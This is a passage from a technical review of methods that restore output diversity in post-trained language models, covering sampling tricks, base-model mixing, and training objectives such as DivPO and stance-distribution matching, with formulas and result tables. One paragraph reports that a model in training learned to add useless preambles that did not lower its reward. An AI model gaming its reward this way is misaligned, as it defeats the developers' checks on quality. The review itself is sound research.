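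Varying the prompt between calls is another option. Jang and colleagues varied the order of survey answers, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona. With no extra calls, the average error against human surveys, measured as total variation distance, fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had no such effect.

### Mixing a base model with a post-trained one

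Anyone with access to both the base and post-trained versions of a model can combine them during generation. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) introduces BACo, which selects one of the two models to supply each token. A threshold controls how much each contributes, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* explains. In principle, the base model could supply an unusual setting for a story and the post-trained model could write most of the sentences. BARE similarly has a post-trained model edit a base model's finished drafts, and it doesn't need access to token probabilities.

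*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces selected layers of the post-trained model with those of the base model. Restoring the same number of the earliest or latest layers worked less well. On open-ended questions, the restored models remained more diverse than the others when every model used Verbalized Sampling, and their precision remained high. Changing the weights and changing the prompt can therefore complement each other.

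### What the methods cost

| Method | Quality | Tokens and calls | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | More errors at every token | No extra | Temperature setting |
| List or Verbalized Sampling | Small loss for short answers, often large for stories | Little extra if all answers are useful, about five times as much for one answer from five | Any chat model |
| New answer with earlier ones visible | Slightly less useful than lists as training data | Input grows with every answer | Any chat model |
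| Random string in the prompt | No loss with Opus, clear loss in stories with some open models | Very little extra | Any chat model |
| Gacha Decoding | Some loss in chat, none in Opus's stories | Seven calls per chat answer or story | Any chat model and a random number generator |
| BACo | Depends on the base model's share | Two models to run | Token probabilities from both models |
| Restored layers | High precision on open-ended questions | No extra during generation | Weights of both models |

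Showing the model its earlier answers quickly becomes expensive. To generate 100 answers of 500 tokens each, the model has to process about 2.5 million tokens of earlier text, although a provider may charge less for repeated input. On chat requests, about 55 answers from Gacha matched the variety of 256 from lists, but Gacha takes about 385 calls to produce those 55. The lists take far fewer than 256 calls, because each call returns several answers.

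### Does this contradict the Olmo 3 study?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but the only inference-time change they tested was suppressing the models' reasoning. They did not try raising the temperature of the post-trained models, asking for lists, using Verbalized Sampling, making random choices outside the model, or mixing the post-trained models with the base model.

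The conclusion is too strong as a general claim. Verbalized Sampling increased diversity after every stage of post-training that Zhang and colleagues tested, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The Olmo 3 models would probably gain less, because they are small and these prompts work best with more capable models.

Rewording an ordinary prompt does not restore diversity across repeated calls. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one random answer per call, including some that warned it about its bias, and none came close to the target proportions. A better prompt also can't recover an answer that the model no longer gives even when asked to list the possibilities. If post-training has removed an opinion or a type of attack to that extent, developers have to change the training or add material from other sources.

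## Can training preserve diversity?

Training can preserve much of the diversity that post-training normally removes, at least in small models that write stories or solve problems with many valid answers. The loss in performance ranges from almost none on standard benchmarks to about a third fewer correct first attempts on some mathematics problems. There is much less evidence for red-teaming, synthetic data and simulated survey respondents, the uses that need diversity most, because most experiments test creative writing or reasoning.

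### Splitting the KL penalty in two

The KL penalty in RLHF does two jobs. It favours spreading probability over many responses, and it discourages responses that the starting model considers unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own weight:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref(y), which is high when the model writes things the starting model rarely would. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary RLHF objective. The best possible model is now

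π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and the starting model gives both equally often. With α and β both at 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are about a million to one. Raising α to 1 lowers them to 4 to 1, which matches the raters' split.

Combining a large α with a small β also weakens the starting model's influence. In the earlier example, where 70% of raters prefer an answer, ordinary RLHF with a weight of 1 overshot to about 90% because the starting model already favoured that answer. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the result is 73%.

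In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of α between β and 1, perhaps partly because the preference data is noisy. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the study's datasets, probably often because someone made a mistake, and a model that matches the raters' split also reproduces their mistakes.

Raising α resembles raising the temperature of whole responses instead of single tokens. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat requests, raising α gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. It beat every sampling method, including min-p, on six of the nine pairings.

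The mathematics results show who is worse off because of the extra variety. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems solved in at least one attempt, with α set to 1.1 times β.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
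| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Plain DPO is better for someone who samples only one answer. The new objective does better only on hard problems when the model gets many attempts. With min-p sampling added to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, but the new objective, with its separate weights, still did better on the harder MATH dataset.

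### Correcting for frequent answers

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to common answers receiving more of the learning signal. They propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's current probability. They estimate this probability from how often the answer appears in the group of samples.

Suppose six of eight samples give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B and one is wrong. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and each reward is divided by the answer's share of the samples. Each A then earns 1 ÷ (6/8), or 1.33, and B earns 1 ÷ (1/8), or 8. Subtracting the average of 2 gives each A an advantage of −0.67, B +6 and the wrong answer −2. Training therefore shifts probability from A to B until the two are equally common. In the idealised version, each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward, which is also the target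 for GFlowNet attackers.

The main language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles for which researchers can list every valid answer. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in each trained model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
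| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

KL regularisation alone did not achieve these very large gains. In a drug-discovery test, the method also found 1,580 different molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for an established method. Recovery counts only valid answers, so nonsense can't raise it, but it doesn't measure how many invalid answers a model gave.

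With graded rewards, the target lowers quality because an answer that earns half as much reward as the best one should appear half as often, whereas ordinary training would nearly eliminate it. The frequency estimates are also noisy. On the causal task, recovery was only 17.6% with groups of four and varied erratically between 25.6% and 43.9% with larger groups and different limits on the scaling.

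The method also works only when answers repeat. Two stories almost never match word for word, so each would have the same frequency in its group and the scaling would change nothing. To use the method on stories or attacks, a developer would first need a classifier that sorts them into kinds. Even then, variety within each kind can disappear. On the grid with two destinations, the corrected model kept visiting both but settled on a few of the paths to each.

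### Preferring rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes the response pairs used for training. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. The method, DivPO, then trains the model to prefer the rarest of the high-scoring responses over the most common of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary DPO would contrast the best response with the worst. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by a judge model.

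In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. All correctly formatted personas received the same reward, so DivPO's training pairs favoured rare valid personas over common valid ones. The researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to limit the loss of quality. Compared with DPO, DivPO improved the average diversity of the three attributes by up to 45.6% and also had better quality. For stories, they report a 74.6% gain in diversity with similar win rates.

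### Why a bonus for difference needs a quality threshold

Reinforcement learning can reward difference directly, but a simple bonus for difference also rewards odd or broken text. Suppose quality is scored from −1 to 1, and the bonus is 100 times an answer's distance from its nearest neighbor. A good, fairly typical answer at a distance of 0.1 scores 1 + 10 = 11. A garbled answer that resembles almost nothing else, at a distance of 0.4, scores −1 + 40 = 39. If the bonus is only 1 times the distance, the good answer scores higher, but the incentive to differ is tiny.

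*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses this with a threshold:

reward = quality + 100 · gate · (distance to the nearest other answer) + penalties

The gate is 1 if an answer's quality score clears a threshold and 0 otherwise. Five answers from the original model set the threshold for each prompt. The penalties are negative terms for excessive length, a change of language and faulty formatting. In the example, the garbled answer gets no credit for its distance and scores −1.

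During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under system prompts from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The role numbers have no meaning at first, but training pushes the roles towards different kinds of response because the bonus depends on how much each answer differs from the closest of the other five. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B.

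Comparisons with other versions of the reward support using the threshold. Simply adding the bonus to the quality score produced little variety at a weight of 1, while weights of 10 and 100 lowered benchmark accuracy when the model answered in its roles. Rewarding difference alone produced the most diverse model, but its accuracy in those roles collapsed.

The next table compares Qwen3-8B trained with this method and with DivPO. Distance is the average embedding distance between answers to the same Infinity-Chat request.

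| Measure | Original | DivPO | Six roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Answer quality on NoveltyBench, no reasoning | 4.58 | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Benchmark accuracy, no reasoning | 62.9% | 66.2% | 73.2% |
| Distance, with reasoning | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Answer quality on NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 4.90 | 5.06 | 3.39 |
| Benchmark accuracy, with reasoning | 75.8% | 71.7% | 76.8% |

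Diversity and quality rise together without reasoning, but with reasoning, diversity rises much further and NoveltyBench quality falls by almost a third. A distance of 0.91 implies an average similarity of 0.09, which is lower than for random pairs in the original Infinity-Chat study, though that study used a different embedding model. Many of these answers may therefore be poor replies to the request. High benchmark accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the researchers measured accuracy without the roles and distance with them.

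The threshold is only as reliable as the reward model it depends on. During training, GLM-4-9B switched languages in its answers so often that the researchers had to raise the penalty sharply, and it learned to add useless preambles that didn't lower its reward. The roles can also develop their own repetitive patterns. When asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles gave six different books, but three of the titles begin with "The Night" and a fourth is *The Midnight Library*.

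### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues start from the observation that fine-tuning changes both what responses are about and how well the model writes them. A developer usually wants only the second change. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates the two with short tags for a text's topic, setting, characters and so on:

1. During pretraining, another model tags each passage, and the model in training learns to write the tags before the text.
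2. During fine-tuning, the example responses carry tags too, but the loss ignores them. The model learns how to respond given certain tags, not which tags to choose.
3. When someone uses the model, it first samples its own tags, such as a location of Baghdad, and then writes a response that fits them.

With z for the tags, the aim is

P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z)

where the choice of tags, R, comes from pretraining and the writing, Q, comes from fine-tuning.

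For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of story attributes was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method. The new method therefore closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Benchmark accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.3% with the new method and 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The ordinary model wrote about fewer topics when its data covered fewer, which supports the view that fine-tuning copies the diversity of its data. The annotated model's output depended much less on the number of topics in the data.

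Most of the added burden is in pretraining, where a developer has to tag the text and the tags take up space that ordinary text would otherwise fill. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left diversity close to the ordinary level, so developers can't easily use the method to fix an existing model. The experiments also stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Later reinforcement learning could narrow the choice of tags again unless developers keep the reward from influencing that choice.

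### Preference data with different candidates

Developers can also change the comparisons that raters see. Suppose both candidate responses come from a model that expresses view A 95% of the time and view B 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 902 contain A twice and only 95 contain both views. Raters then spend most of their effort choosing between versions of the same opinion, and the reward model learns little about how many people prefer B. If developers select pairs that express different views, all 1,000 comparisons can provide that information.

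Better comparisons alone don't prevent diversity collapse, because ordinary RLHF with a small KL weight can still train the model to drop answers that a minority of raters prefer, even when the majority is modest. DivPO avoids this problem by selecting pairs for rarity as well as quality, but the preferences it trains on no longer reflect only the raters' judgments.

### Setting the mix of viewpoints in advance

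Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, lets a developer specify how often each viewpoint should appear. If p_π is the mix of viewpoints in the model's responses and q is the chosen target, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − w · KL( p_π ‖ q )

where w is the weight on the target. The researchers prove that the ideal solution changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Among responses that share a viewpoint, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would leave them, so the reward still favours the better-written ones.

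Suppose the starting model and the target are both evenly split between two viewpoints, and responses expressing one of them always earn Δ more reward. Ordinary RLHF favors that viewpoint by odds of exp(Δ/β), while the new objective favors it by odds of exp(Δ/(β + w)). With Δ = 0.1, β = 0.01 and w = 1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 under ordinary RLHF and 1.1 to 1 under the new objective. If Δ is 1 instead, the odds under the new objective are about 2.7 to 1, so a large reward gap can still move the mix away from the target.

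In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded a Llama model for taking one side of a cultural-value dimension while setting a target for a different dimension. A judge model placed each answer on a seven-point scale.

| Run | Answers on the rewarded side, before → after | KL divergence from the target, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Target for views on hierarchy | 43% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Target for individualism | 82% → 91% | 1.12 → 0.67 |

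Both runs moved towards the target without reaching it. In the second, the improvement came mainly from fewer neutral answers. Many of its questions involved both dimensions, so the reward and the target conflicted.

The practical version matches the mix of answers across all relevant prompts together, because estimating it for each prompt would take many samples. This is an important weakness for surveys. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always giving one side on half the questions and always giving the other side on the rest, so 1,000 simulated people would all give the same answer to any one question.

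### Who chooses the target?

In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses the target distribution. Dierking and colleagues used symmetric splits and left how to make that choice to future work. The other methods also favour some distribution, but they don't require anyone to specify it.

| Method | Distribution it favours |
|---|---|
| Separate weights, with α at 1 | The raters' split, adjusted by the starting model |
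| Inverse probability scaling | Each answer in proportion to its reward |
| DivPO and the six roles | Acceptable answers that differ from one another, in no set proportions |
| Annotation-anchored training | The mix of content in the pretraining text |
| Stance-distribution matching | Whatever the developer specifies |

For a simulated survey, the target is fairly easy to choose in principle, because it should be the population being surveyed. A public assistant has no such obvious target. Matching a national survey would give minority views little space and suit only one country, while giving every view equal space would make fringe opinions look as common as mainstream ones. Developers must also decide which questions call for a range of views, since a 50/50 split on a settled factual question would be misleading. In the experiments, a judge model classified which questions were relevant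 to the target, so its mistakes would also affect the result.

If developers state a target distribution explicitly, outsiders can at least see the choice and object to it. A distribution that results from the available raters or pretraining text also reflects choices, but they are harder to find.

### Which of the three uses have researchers tested?

None of the experiments above trains an attack generator. HypoSpace is the closest comparison because, like red-teaming, it has many valid answers and an automatic check for success. Inverse probability scaling could suit red-teaming if a classifier sorted attacks by strategy, and the quality threshold could require an attack to succeed before it earns credit for novelty. Earlier red-teaming work took a similar approach by multiplying success by novelty. But the set of possible attacks is open-ended and defenders can change, so the HypoSpace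 gains may not carry over.

For synthetic data, the closest test is DivPO's persona task. It shows that training can produce a wider range of names, cities and occupations, but not that a student model would learn more from them. It might not, because Jung and colleagues found that adding personas to mathematics problems made the text more diverse without adding much useful content. Tags for the intended solution method might work better. Springer and colleagues suggest this extension but leave it to future work.

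Survey fidelity has been tested only indirectly. Slocum and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and found a wider spread of stances when α was twice β than with plain DPO. A higher token temperature produced a similar spread but less coherent text. The test included no human distribution for comparison, so the extra spread could be closer to real opinion or further from it. The symmetric targets in stance-distribution matching have the same limitation. Fine-tuning on real survey answers, as Park and colleagues did, remains the more direct approach to simulating survey respondents.

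### One model or separate models?

An assistant should usually answer the same question consistently, but a generator should vary its answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* is the clearest attempt to combine both behaviors in one model. The model gives varied answers when the system prompt contains a role and answers normally otherwise.

The model's weights have changed, and its results differ even in the second setting, which the paper describes as a return to the model's standard behaviour. Without reasoning, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 22.2% to 57.9%. With reasoning, its GSM8K score fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. A developer would therefore have to evaluate the second setting as a new model. The varied setting also needs its own safety tests, since *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that more varied answers may be more misleading or unsafe.

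Annotation-anchored training might also let a developer control diversity through the prompt, by including tags for varied answers and leaving them out for consistent ones. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories without first sampling tags, its diversity fell to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of ordinary fine-tuning. Training with separate entropy and reference weights doesn't offer this control in the prompt, and its lower accuracy on single attempts makes it a poor default for an assistant.

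Developers can avoid these compromises by using a separate model to generate samples. The RL-Zero models in the Olmo 3 study kept most of their base model's diversity but were worse assistants, which matters less if they are used only to generate samples. The generator doesn't have to be a complete second model. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. A developer could load the additional weights only when generating diverse samples.

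For red-teaming and synthetic data, a separate generator seems the safer choice. Developers use it internally, so they can filter its output and tune it for variety without affecting users. A separate model also suits simulated surveys, because they must reproduce the spread of answers in a particular population, while an assistant needs to give reliable answers. A single model that can switch between modes makes more sense when the same users sometimes want one answer and sometimes want several, as in creative writing. The evidence that one model can do both well comes from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but post-training seems to remove more diversity from larger models.
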